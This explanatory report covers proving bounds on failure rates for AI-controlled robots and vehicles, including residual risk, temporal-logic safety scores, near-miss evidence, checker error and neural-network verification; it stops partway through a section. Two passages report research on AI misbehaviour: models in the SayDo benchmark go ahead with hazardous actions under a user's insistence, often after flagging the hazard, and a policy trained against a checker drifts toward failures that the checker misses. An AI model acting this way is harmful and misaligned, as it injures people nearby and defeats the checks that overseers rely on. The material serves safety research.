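# Methods for assuring the safety of AI-controlled machines, and how far each supports a proven bound on the failure rate

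## What it means to prove that a machine is safe enough

An embodied agent is a machine with sensors and actuators, such as a self-driving car, drone, delivery robot or household robot, in which a learned model determines the actions. The rule that maps what the agent senses to what it does is its policy, usually a neural network that engineers train on data instead of programming line by line. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such systems as closing a loop of perception, decision and action through physical hardware. Unlike a chatbot's mistakes, mistakes in this loop result in physical movement. Another survey, *From bits to atoms* (2026), warns that a local fault, a cyberattack or an unsafe decision can cause harm in the real world.

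Developers mostly report how often their agents complete a task. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that physical safety gets too little attention by comparison. Its benchmark of 1,092 single-moment tasks and 540 longer ones tests whether a model spots a hazard and deals with it properly, which is useful for ranking models. But regulators and pedestrians need a failure rate, which is how often a particular machine will do something unsafe in the places where it will work. A score on a set of test tasks gives that rate only if the tasks are as common in the set as they are in use.

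One hypothetical example is a delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements and crosses roads. A crossing is unsafe if the robot ever moves faster than 1 metre per second while within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian. The operator will accept the robot if fewer than 1 crossing in 100,000 is unsafe.

### Residual risk

A scenario is one complete episode of the agent acting in its surroundings. For the robot it is everything that happens between one kerb and the other, including the rain, the parked van and the child who changes her mind halfway. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, use a failure function f, which gives 1 to an unsafe scenario and 0 to a safe one, and define residual risk as its expected value:

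$$\text{residual risk} = E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)]$$

Here x is a scenario and P(x; φ, π) is the scenario distribution, which gives the probability of each scenario. Since f is always 0 or 1, its average over that distribution is the probability that a scenario turns out unsafe, which is the true failure rate. If f instead measured the severity of harm, with a bruise scoring lower than a broken leg, the same formula would give the expected harm.

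φ stands for the dynamics of the agent and π for the dynamics of its surroundings, including road layout, weather, and the habits of drivers and pedestrians. The distribution depends on both, so no fixed list of situations can be used to compare all robots. For example, a robot that waits longer at the kerb than another meets different traffic.

Some parts of π, such as the weather, hardly react to the agent, but others do. For example, teenagers may discover that the robot brakes for them and start jumping out to watch it stop. He and colleagues propose treating reactive variables as adversarial, within limits set by law and domain knowledge, and so computing the risk in the reasonable worst case. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the rate anyone should expect to observe.

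The threshold θ is the failure rate below which people accept the agent as safe enough. For the robot it is 10⁻⁵ per crossing. The right value comes from standards, regulators and public tolerance rather than from the mathematics. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explicitly does not assume that the same level is acceptable for all machines and uses.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose the developer simulates 200,000 crossings and finds one unsafe. The estimated failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the threshold. In the notation of He and colleagues this is an empirical estimate:

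$$\text{residual risk} \approx \frac{f(x_1)+f(x_2)+\dots+f(x_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{each } x_i \text{ drawn from } P(x;\hat\phi,\hat\pi)$$

The fraction is the number of unsafe runs divided by the total number of runs, n. The hats mark the simulator's versions of the robot and the street, which differ from the real ones. The estimate can therefore be wrong because of chance or because of these differences. Even with a perfect simulator, a robot with a true rate of 1 in 50,000, twice the threshold, would show one unsafe run or none about 9 times in 100, so the result here doesn't prove that the robot is safe enough. He and colleagues also warn that testing in a simulator may understate the real risk. Testing in the real street avoids the simulator's errors, but it takes far more time and money and exposes people to an unproven machine.

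At the opposite extreme stands the deterministic guarantee, a proof that no scenario in a stated set is unsafe:

$$S, Env \models \forall x \in X,\ x \text{ is safe}$$

S is the agent, Env is its surroundings, X is the set of all scenarios, and ⊨ means that the left side guarantees the right side. The claim involves no probabilities, and a single counterexample refutes it. A simple way to give the delivery robot such a guarantee is to fit a governor that caps its speed at 0.9 metres per second. Then f is 0 on every crossing, whatever the pedestrians do, provided the governor also holds on a wet ramp. But the robot then needs over 13 seconds to cross a 12-metre road that it could cross in 6 at 2 metres per second. Engineers call this conservativeness. Without the cap, no policy can make the claim true on a street where someone may run out from behind a van too close for the robot to brake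 in time.

He and colleagues blame conservativeness, together with the computing time that proofs about large networks demand, for the failure of deterministic guarantees to spread to complex machines. They know of no autonomous vehicle that anyone has shown to be free of crashes in real driving. Their preferred alternative is the probabilistic guarantee:

$$S, Env \models E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)] < \theta$$

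This claim allows some unsafe scenarios, as long as they are rare enough. The idea predates their name for it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) had already replaced the goal of safety in every traffic situation with estimating the probability, under standard traffic conditions, that a continuous measure of safety falls below a limit.

The formula for a provable claim replaces the ≈ with a strict inequality and the estimates, marked by hats, with true values. A valid proof must therefore allow for an unlucky sample and for differences between the simulator and real streets, for which He and colleagues add separate error terms to the observed failure rate. In the example, the claim fails once we allow for an unlucky sample, because one unsafe run in 200,000 supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 42,000 at the usual 95% confidence, well above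 θ.

Deterministic and statistical guarantees share the sign ⊨, but only a deterministic proof rules out a false conclusion, provided its assumptions hold. A statistical guarantee means that either the residual risk is below θ or the test sample was unusually misleading, and the procedure keeps the probability of such a sample small. In their position paper, He and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees can be about as reliable as deterministic ones and nearly as feasible as simulation. They do not certify an actual machine, however, and they concede that the direct statistical route still lacks a general framework, without which its performance in practice "still cannot be assured".

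### Numbers that look alike

A statement such as "with 99.9% confidence, the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000" contains two probabilities that readers often confuse. The failure rate is a property of the robot, while the confidence level is how often the statistical procedure would give a correct bound if one repeated the whole test many times. So 95% confidence does not mean that 5% of crossings go wrong. A developer can raise the confidence without changing the robot, by quoting a looser bound or running more tests.

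Assessors need the distinction because nobody can look up the true rate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on software assurance, separates the aleatory probability of a dangerous failure, which belongs to the system and which in general nobody knows, from the epistemic probability, which reflects what an assessor can know from the evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the same place: one can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty, so confidence in the claim needs a formal treatment of its own. A little arithmetic shows why. Let an assessor be 95% sure that the robot's rate is below 1 in 100,000 and have nothing at all to say about the other 5%. In the worst case that remainder hides a robot that fails every time, and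 the assessor's overall probability of an unsafe next crossing is then about 5%, with the tiny rate contributing almost nothing. (This 95% is a degree of belief, which is a different thing again from the confidence level of a repeated procedure, although the two often carry the same number.)

Failure rates are also hard to compare when their units differ. He and colleagues cite acceptable levels of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for crashes of autonomous vehicles, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. These can't be ranked by their exponents alone. If the delivery robot makes 4 crossings per mile and 12 per hour, its threshold of 10⁻⁵ per crossing equals 4 × 10⁻⁵ per mile or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The choice of unit also changes what counts as an improvement, since a long detour over empty pavement lowers the rate per mile but not the rate per crossing.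 For people living nearby, the relevant figure may be the total number of unsafe crossings. A thousand robots making 50 crossings a day each, exactly at the threshold, would produce an unsafe crossing every two days on average.

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate in particular situations. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared records of 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving systems generally had a lower chance of an accident in most similar situations. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports that the study found a higher chance at dawn or dusk and when turning. Suppose the delivery robot has the same weakness at dusk. If 1% of its crossings happen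 then, 9 in 10,000 of those are unsafe, and all the others are perfectly safe, its average is 9 in a million. The robot passes because the accepted rate is 10 in a million, but someone who meets it at dusk faces 90 times that rate. A bound on residual risk is a bound on the average, so protecting people in each situation requires stating and proving a separate bound for each.

Verification checks that a machine meets its specification, and validation checks that it is safe and fit for its actual use. The robot with the speed governor passes verification but may fail validation, because it could still be in the middle of the road when the lights change. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* describes a car that runs a red light, harming nobody, to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether the car acted correctly depends on what the specification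 forbids. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of specifying safety to a missing middle layer, because a goal like "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and neural activations are precise but mean nothing by themselves. The 1-metre-per-second rule is an attempt at something in between.

### Too many scenarios, too few failures

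Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Six variables might describe a crossing, say the pedestrian's distance, speed and heading, the robot's speed, the light and the grip of the road. If each can take ten values, there are a million combinations, which a simulator running a million crossings a second would finish in one second. With twelve variables it would need nearly twelve days, and with twenty it would need about three million years.

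Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in his work on dynamic programming. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, state the general result that optimising, approximating or integrating a function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations on a grid, if all we know about the function is that it cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Twenty variables is a modest number, since a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000. The failure function is also harder to handle than the functions in that formula because it jumps from 0 to 1, so the grid can miss a small region of unsafe scenarios between two of its points.

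This problem mainly affects deterministic guarantees, which have to cover every scenario. The main attraction of the probabilistic claim is that random sampling largely avoids the problem. If p is the true failure rate, the typical error of the observed rate after n independent trials is √(p(1−p)/n), which does not depend on the number of variables.

Suppose a delivery robot is tested on 1,000 real crossings. If its rate of unsafe crossings is exactly at the threshold, it will have no unsafe crossings in 99 of 100 such tests. A robot with ten times that rate will have none in about 90 of 100, and a perfect robot will never have any. A clean record on 1,000 crossings therefore barely distinguishes between the three.

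Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. Their examples, from driving, are more extreme than the delivery robot. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 10⁸ miles, and some commentators want automated cars to be up to 100 times safer than that. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating reliability on fatalities and injuries by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, or tens to hundreds of years for the fleets that existed at the time. The problem predates learned policies. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that no available method or combination of methods could validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse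 of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 crossings is demanding but not hopeless, and is far less strict than aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

It also matters whether safety can be shown before a machine enters service. A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a system-safety mailing list, points out that statistics show most large airliner types have turned out to have low accident rates, but that it is hard to tell at certification whether a new type will be one of them. A large fleet of autonomous vehicles accumulates miles quickly once it is on the road, but by then the people in the street are taking part in the test.

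The rarity of safety-critical scenarios hampers training as well as testing. A learning algorithm improves a network by estimating the direction in which to adjust its parameters (the gradient), which it does by averaging over a batch of data. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider the case in which uneventful scenarios contribute only noise to this average. They compare the ordinary estimate with one that keeps only the contributions of the safety-critical scenarios. Both estimates are correct on average, but if one scenario in a million is critical, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity because they measure rarity in powers of ten; in terms of the probability of a critical scenario, the factor is the inverse. The result assumes that the size of a scenario's contribution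 is independent of whether the scenario is critical, which they expect to hold approximately at the start of training. Even with these qualifications, an agent produces fewer failures to learn from as it improves.

Either curse, rarity or high dimensionality, is manageable alone. He and colleagues point to offshore platforms, where failures are rare but engineers can compute the physics, and to Go, where the number of positions is astronomical but a program can generate as many losses as needed. Embodied agents in open surroundings face both curses at once, and each undermines the usual remedy for the other. The classic remedy for rarity is importance sampling, which deliberately tests risky scenarios more often and corrects for it afterwards. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint notes that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Deep learning handles many variables well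 but needs plenty of examples of the thing to be learned, and these are scarce when failures are rare.

### The premises of a probabilistic claim

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the Norwegian assurance company DNV, recommends that after a successful test campaign, "we found no failures in this sample" be replaced with a statement that, under listed assumptions, the failure rate lies below a computed bound at a chosen confidence level. DNV's assumptions are that the simulator or test site resembles the real system closely enough, that the operating distribution is appropriate, and that the statistical conditions behind the bound hold. A claim about a machine in service also requires that failure was defined correctly and that nothing relevant changes after testing. Counting DNV's first two assumptions as one, such a claim rests on four premises.

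Failure has to be defined before failures can be counted. If a stationary robot trips an old man, the rule about speed and distance scores the crossing as safe, and testing more crossings will not reveal the mistake. The error terms in He et al. cover sampling error and inaccuracies in the simulated agent and surroundings, but not a wrong definition of failure, f.

The test scenarios must have the same distribution as those the robot will meet in real use within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather and speeds in which the operator intends to run it. For example, the robot that is unsafe only at dusk passed its summer tests with a failure rate of 9 in a million, when 1% of its crossings fell at dusk. In winter that share rises to 2% and the failure rate to 18 in a million, nearly twice the threshold, even though the software is unchanged. The premise applies to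 simulators too, because a simulated street with unusually careful pedestrians has a scenario distribution that doesn't match any real street.

The bound must follow from the evidence. Most statistical formulas assume that the trials are independent, and a thousand crossings of the same quiet road on the same afternoon are much weaker evidence than a thousand crossings of different roads at different times. Most also assume that the developer fixed the number of trials in advance. The formula does not justify the bound if the developer keeps testing until the results look good, or repairs the robot after each failure and still counts the earlier runs without a failure.

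The remaining premise is that nothing relevant changes between the test and the use. Streets change slowly, and He and colleagues think that occasionally refitting the environment model to new data will keep up with them. Zheng and colleagues are more cautious about deployment, where degraded sensors, unforeseen surroundings and changing human behaviour can all break the assumptions behind a test. Software changes faster than streets, and in announcing its paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, DNV (2026) argues that AI does not behave like a fixed component, so one-time assurance is insufficient. Another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread still recommends checking whether a claim would hold if everything stayed the same and all the evidence remained relevant, since many claims fail even then.

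A machine that has been proven safe enough has to be proven safe again after every update. He and colleagues accept that a single update can change the agent's behaviour enough to require a new proof, and they know of no effective solution that anyone has put into practice. If it takes a month to collect the crossings needed to certify one version of the delivery robot, and the developer ships a new version every fortnight, the robot in use never has a proof that covers its current version.

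## Deciding what counts as a failure and detecting it

For a computer to count unsafe crossings, "unsafe" must be defined as something it can calculate. The delivery robot must never move faster than 1 metre per second while within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian, and this rule is nearly in that form already. The remaining step is to express "never" and "while" as calculations, which must cover the whole crossing rather than a single moment.

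### From a rule to a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about quantities that vary over time. As Maler and Ničković describe it, STL adds numerical conditions, such as "the speed is below 1", to an earlier real-time logic. It can also express deadlines. In one of their examples, once a trigger switches on, a signal has to drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

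Let d(t) be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest pedestrian at time t, v(t) its speed in metres per second, and T the length of the crossing. The robot's rule is then:

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(d(t) > 0.5 \ \lor\ v(t) \le 1\big)$$

G means "at all times in the interval" and ∨ means "or", so at every moment the robot must be either far enough away or slow enough.

A rule in this form gives a yes or no. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed a numerical version, which researchers call robustness. Each condition becomes a margin, "or" becomes the larger of two margins, and "at all times" becomes the smallest value over the crossing:

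$$\rho(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\ \max\big(d(t)-0.5,\ \ 1-v(t)\big)$$

Here are three moments from one crossing:

| Moment | Distance d | Speed v | d − 0.5 | 1 − v | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 2.0 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.5 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Alongside | 0.4 m | 0.7 m/s | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pulling away | 0.6 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

If these are the worst moments, the crossing scores 0.1, because the robot sped up when it was only 10 centimetres outside the limit. If the pedestrian had been 0.45 metres away at that point, both margins would have been negative and the score would have been −0.05. By a theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a positive score implies that the crossing obeys the rule, and a negative score implies that it breaks the rule. A crossing that scores exactly zero may obey or break the rule,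 so a cautious tester sets the failure function f to 1 when ρ ≤ 0 and to 0 otherwise.

*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) explains the score as the amount of noise the signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. With a score of 0.1, the crossing remains safe if the distance and speed measurements are each wrong by less than 0.1. The score also distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one, which helps testers search for failures.

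The size of the score needs careful interpretation, though, because the formula compares metres with metres per second. Measuring distance in centimetres would change the scores but not their signs. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing each violation by a fixed scale and capping the result at 1. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, whereas a yes-or-no check treats them the same. They warn that equal scores under different rules don't mean equal harm.

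Checking the whole episode, not only whether the robot reached its goal, also changes the results a lot. Fan and colleagues scored simulated runs of 24 robot policies against eight kinds of rule, covering such things as contact force, tilted objects and objects knocked aside. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a rule in 18–28% of runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one rule.

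### When a near miss is evidence about a crash

Collisions are rare enough that a test may contain none, so road-safety researchers have long counted close calls as well. Gettman and Shelby (2008), in *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), TechBrief*, define a traffic conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide without evasive action. Surrogate safety measures quantify how close the road users came to colliding.

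Time to collision is the time left before two road users hit each other if both keep their current path and speed. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 3 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If the pedestrian steps off a manhole cover and the robot rolls onto it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

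*Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) points out that post-encroachment time needs no assumption about speed, direction or collision, because it measures what happened instead of forecasting it. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) considers it suitable for crossing paths but less valid for one car following another. It can also miss a close call. If a robot brakes to a halt 10 centimetres from a child and waits for her to walk on, the post-encroachment time is long, even though the time to collision had fallen to a fraction of a second.

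The argument for using near misses as evidence, set out in *HERMES* (2026), is that they share failure mechanisms with crashes and happen far more often. Not everyone accepts this. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) reports that some researchers think a conflict becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action, while others regard conflicts and crashes as mutually exclusive.

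One inference is fairly safe. Almost every collision passes through a very low time to collision first, so an upper bound on the rate of such moments is also an upper bound on the rate of collisions. The trouble is that it may be a very loose one. A realistic crash rate requires another factor:

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{near miss})$$

If the robot has a near miss in 1 of 1,000 crossings, it collides in fewer than 1 in 100,000 crossings only if fewer than 1 in 100 near misses end in a collision. That share is hard to estimate. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many events with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers have no agreed threshold for danger except at very low values. It concludes that surrogate measures, such as time to collision, are reliable for ranking severity but not for quantifying absolute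 risk. Extreme value theory extrapolates from the closest calls to collisions, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to verify.

The share of near misses that end in a crash can also change with a software update. New software that brakes less often but later might halve the number of near misses and triple that share. A near miss is good evidence about crashes when the same fault would cause both, such as detecting a pedestrian too late. A near miss caused by a teenager jumping out on purpose is little help in judging whether the robot can detect a child behind a van.

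The delivery robot's rule is itself a surrogate for injury, because passing someone at 1.1 metres per second and 0.4 metres away usually hurts nobody. Its threshold of 1 in 100,000 therefore limits unsafe crossings, not injuries.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Sensors can measure distance and speed, but many household dangers depend on what an object is. He et al. mention a robot that could start a fire by heating a metal bowl in a microwave oven. The robot could do this while moving gently and doing exactly what its owner asked. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express the rule "never run the microwave with metal inside", but someone has to think of the rule, and another program has to identify the bowl as metal.

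This matters for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. It also matters for robots in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) chooses among skills such as picking and pouring. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents ASIMOV-2.0, a test of whether such models recognise danger. They generated its text, image and video scenarios from real injury reports and a list of operating constraints. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, the models of that time did better on text than on video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body.

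A model that recognises a danger may still fail to avoid it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the scene contains a hazard. In one, the owner asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. In the hazardous version of each task, the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. If the model declines, a scripted operator insists up to three times without adding information about the hazard.

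Alt ran every task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The information that reveals the hazard was available in all six. Models carried out the hazardous action in 14% of episodes in chat and in 47% when they controlled the arm. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, account for the increase. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models never exceeded 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged between 11% and 31% with no trend. For at least some models, a safety test in chat is therefore poor evidence of how safely the same model would control a robot. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before going ahead.

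Every scene counted in these percentages contains a hazard, so they aren't residual risks, which also depend on how common such hazards are. If the model mishandles a tenth of the household tasks that contain one, it causes harm once in 100,000 tasks when one task in 10,000 contains a hazard, and once in 1,000 when one in 100 does. SayDo wasn't designed to measure that frequency. Its object positions are also fixed, so the ten repetitions of a task differ only in the model's random choices.

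A strict definition of failure can also produce an alarming failure rate by itself. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen robot policies on harmful instructions and counted any predicted movement above a small threshold as unsafe. Ten model families acted unsafely 100% of the time by this criterion, but an arm that backed away from a person's hand would also have failed. The result shows that the policies don't stay still, but not that they would all cause injury.

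Alt argues that no specification can list every context. For example, pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker is routine, but it is dangerous if the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid. Exceptions to rules create further gaps. Putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so Fan and colleagues switch off the rule against tilting for the entire task and accept that they can miss unsafe tilting on the way to the rack. Language models can help turn written requirements into test scenarios, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the models hallucinate and that people often have to check the results.

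Alt is right about open-ended jobs, because nobody can show that a list of hazards is complete. Developers can reduce the problem by narrowing the job. For example, a robot that can't open the microwave needs no rule against heating metal bowls. Developers can also define failure as any injury or damage, whatever the cause. This definition leaves nothing out, but someone still has to notice the harm. In another of Alt's tasks, the robot may put a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge meant for reagents, and any illness would come days later.

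The true rate of harm is at most the rate of listed failures plus the rate of harm that the list misses. Testing against the list does not limit the harm it misses, so such testing cannot by itself prove a bound on the true rate.

### When the checker is wrong

Even with a perfect rule for what counts as a failure, a checker, which can be a person or a program, must decide whether each episode broke it. A simulator supplies exact positions, but on a real street the checker has to estimate them from sensor data. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 checkers for robot policies and found that verdicts become less credible as they become cheaper and quicker. People can judge most directly whether a robot did what its user intended, but they are slow and expensive. Learned models can judge thousands of videos, but their accuracy depends on their training data.

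Automated checkers make some basic mistakes. Wan and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading multimodal models misjudged cases that people find easy, and called a failed attempt to open a drawer a success. In another experiment, one checker's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and AI-generated video of the same tasks. Benchmark developers usually report the robot's success rate, but far less often report their checker's error rate.

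False alarms and missed failures have different consequences. A false alarm makes the robot look worse than it is, and a person can review it. A missed failure makes the robot look safer, and nobody reviews it because nothing was flagged. Fortunately, a developer who knows how often the checker misses failures can correct for it. Let p be the true failure rate and s the probability that the checker flags a real failure. It then correctly flags a fraction sp of all crossings, and false alarms can only add to that. So if testing shows that the flagged rate is at most u:

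$$sp \le u \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{u}{s}$$

Suppose s = 0.8. A bound of 1 in 100,000 on flagged crossings becomes 1 in 80,000 on real failures, and the delivery robot misses its threshold. To meet the threshold, the developer must show that the flagged rate is below 1 in 125,000.

The correction assumes that s is the share of failures in real use that the checker would catch. The failures used to measure s must therefore have the same mix of types as the real ones, though misses needn't be random. Suppose the developer stages failures in daylight and the checker catches 80% of them, but at dusk it would catch only 20%. If real failures are split evenly between daylight and dusk, s is 0.5 and the bound rises to 1 in 50,000. A developer who doesn't know the mix can set s to the lowest catch rate among the failure types, which here multiplies u by five. No correction works for a type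 that the checker never catches, such as someone tripping over the stationary robot.

s is also an estimate. Catching 80 of 100 staged failures only shows, at 95% confidence, that s is above about 0.72. If the bound u holds at 95% confidence too, the two together guarantee only 90%.

To check the model that judged SayDo's text answers, Alt labelled 50 answers himself. He agreed with the model on 48, and both disagreements were false alarms. This is good enough for a benchmark with failure rates in the tens of per cent. But at most 15 of the 50 answers can have been real failures, and catching all 15 would only show that s is above about 0.82.

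s can fall even if nobody touches the checker. Training a robot to satisfy a checker rewards any failure that the checker misses, and Wan and colleagues warn that this drives the robot towards exactly those failures. Their evidence comes from language models, since nobody has yet run the corresponding measurement on robots. They suggest showing the episodes that pass to a panel of other checkers that played no part in the training, and reporting how many the panel rejects.

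Ordinary repairs can have the same effect. For example, a robot might fail 10 times per million crossings, with the checker catching 8 of those failures. The developer fixes the causes of those 8 and tests again. If the other 2 are of a kind the checker always misses, the new version will have no flagged failures however long the test runs, and dividing zero by 0.8 still gives zero. The developer has to measure s again for the new version, using the kinds of failure that remain.

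## Formal verification of neural networks and control loops

A test covers only the episodes that somebody ran, however good its checker is. Formal verification starts from a mathematically described set of inputs and calculates limits that the network's output can't leave for any of them. If those limits lie inside the safe range, the output is safe for every input in the set, including untested ones.

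Formal verification of a neural network is possible because the network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

### Pushing an interval through two neurons

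Suppose a pedestrian is within half a metre of the delivery robot, so it must not go faster than 1 metre per second. A toy network with two ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂, sets the speed v from the brightness x of the camera image, which runs from −1 (dark) to 1 (glare):

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad v=0.4+h_1-h_2$$

A tester who tries darkness and glare gets 0.4 metres per second both times. Interval bound propagation covers every brightness in between by calculating the range of each quantity in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. The speed v is highest when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, and lowest when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, so v lies between −0.6 and 1.4.

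That range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays within the limit of 1. The output can't reach 1.4, because that would require both h₁ = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x is at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x. In a deep network, the resulting overestimate builds up from layer to layer.

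### Straight lines and splits

The CROWN family of methods keeps the connection to x by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. If a neuron's total z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through zero with any slope α from 0 to 1. An upper limit on the speed needs the upper line for h₁, which is (x + 1)/2, and a lower line for h₂. With α = ¼, that line is (2x − 1)/4, and so

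$$v\ \le\ 0.4+\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{2x-1}{4}=1.15$$

The x terms cancel, so the limit of 1.15 holds at every brightness. A flat lower line (α = 0) would have given 1.4 again. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

A bound of 1.15 is still too high to prove the robot safe. Branch and bound tightens it by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each separately. Here the cases divide at x = 0.5, where the neuron h₂ switches on. Below that point, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5, so v is at most 0.9. Above it, h₁ is x and h₂ is 2x − 1, so v = 1.4 − x, which is again at most 0.9. The robot therefore stays within its limit. The bound of 0.9 is exact, because the network commands that speed at x = 0.5, a brightness that a tester who tried only the two extremes would have missed.

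Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear formula, so splitting into enough cases always settles the question. However, the number of possible cases doubles with each neuron. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off (one of which is impossible here), while the number of combinations for 5,152 neurons has 1,551 digits. Real problems usually require far fewer cases to be checked, because most neurons stay on or stay off across a small input set and don't need to be split.

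However, no known verifier is fast on every network. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) translates 3-SAT problems, a famously hard type of logic puzzle, into ReLU networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

### Searching for a counterexample

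Solver-based methods instead search for a counterexample, an input x that makes v greater than 1. They treat the network as a system of equations that such an x would have to satisfy. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It first finds values that satisfy every constraint except the ReLU rule, then repairs the neurons that break that rule one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only when repairs to that neuron keep failing. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. Marabou (2019) is the successor to Reluplex.

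The best tools now combine bound propagation, which is quick but may be inconclusive after a single pass, with solvers, which give exact answers but may take longer than a human lifetime. NeuralSAT, for example, works like a logic solver but uses bounds on the neurons to find contradictions. It records each contradictory combination (such as "h₁ off, h₂ on") so that it never tries it again.

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which was originally tested on 45 networks of 300 neurons each from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Checking one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Marabou wasn't among the ranked tools in the 2025 or 2026 competition, although *Neural Network Verification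 is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) still listed it among the best-performing verifiers.

### How large a network can be

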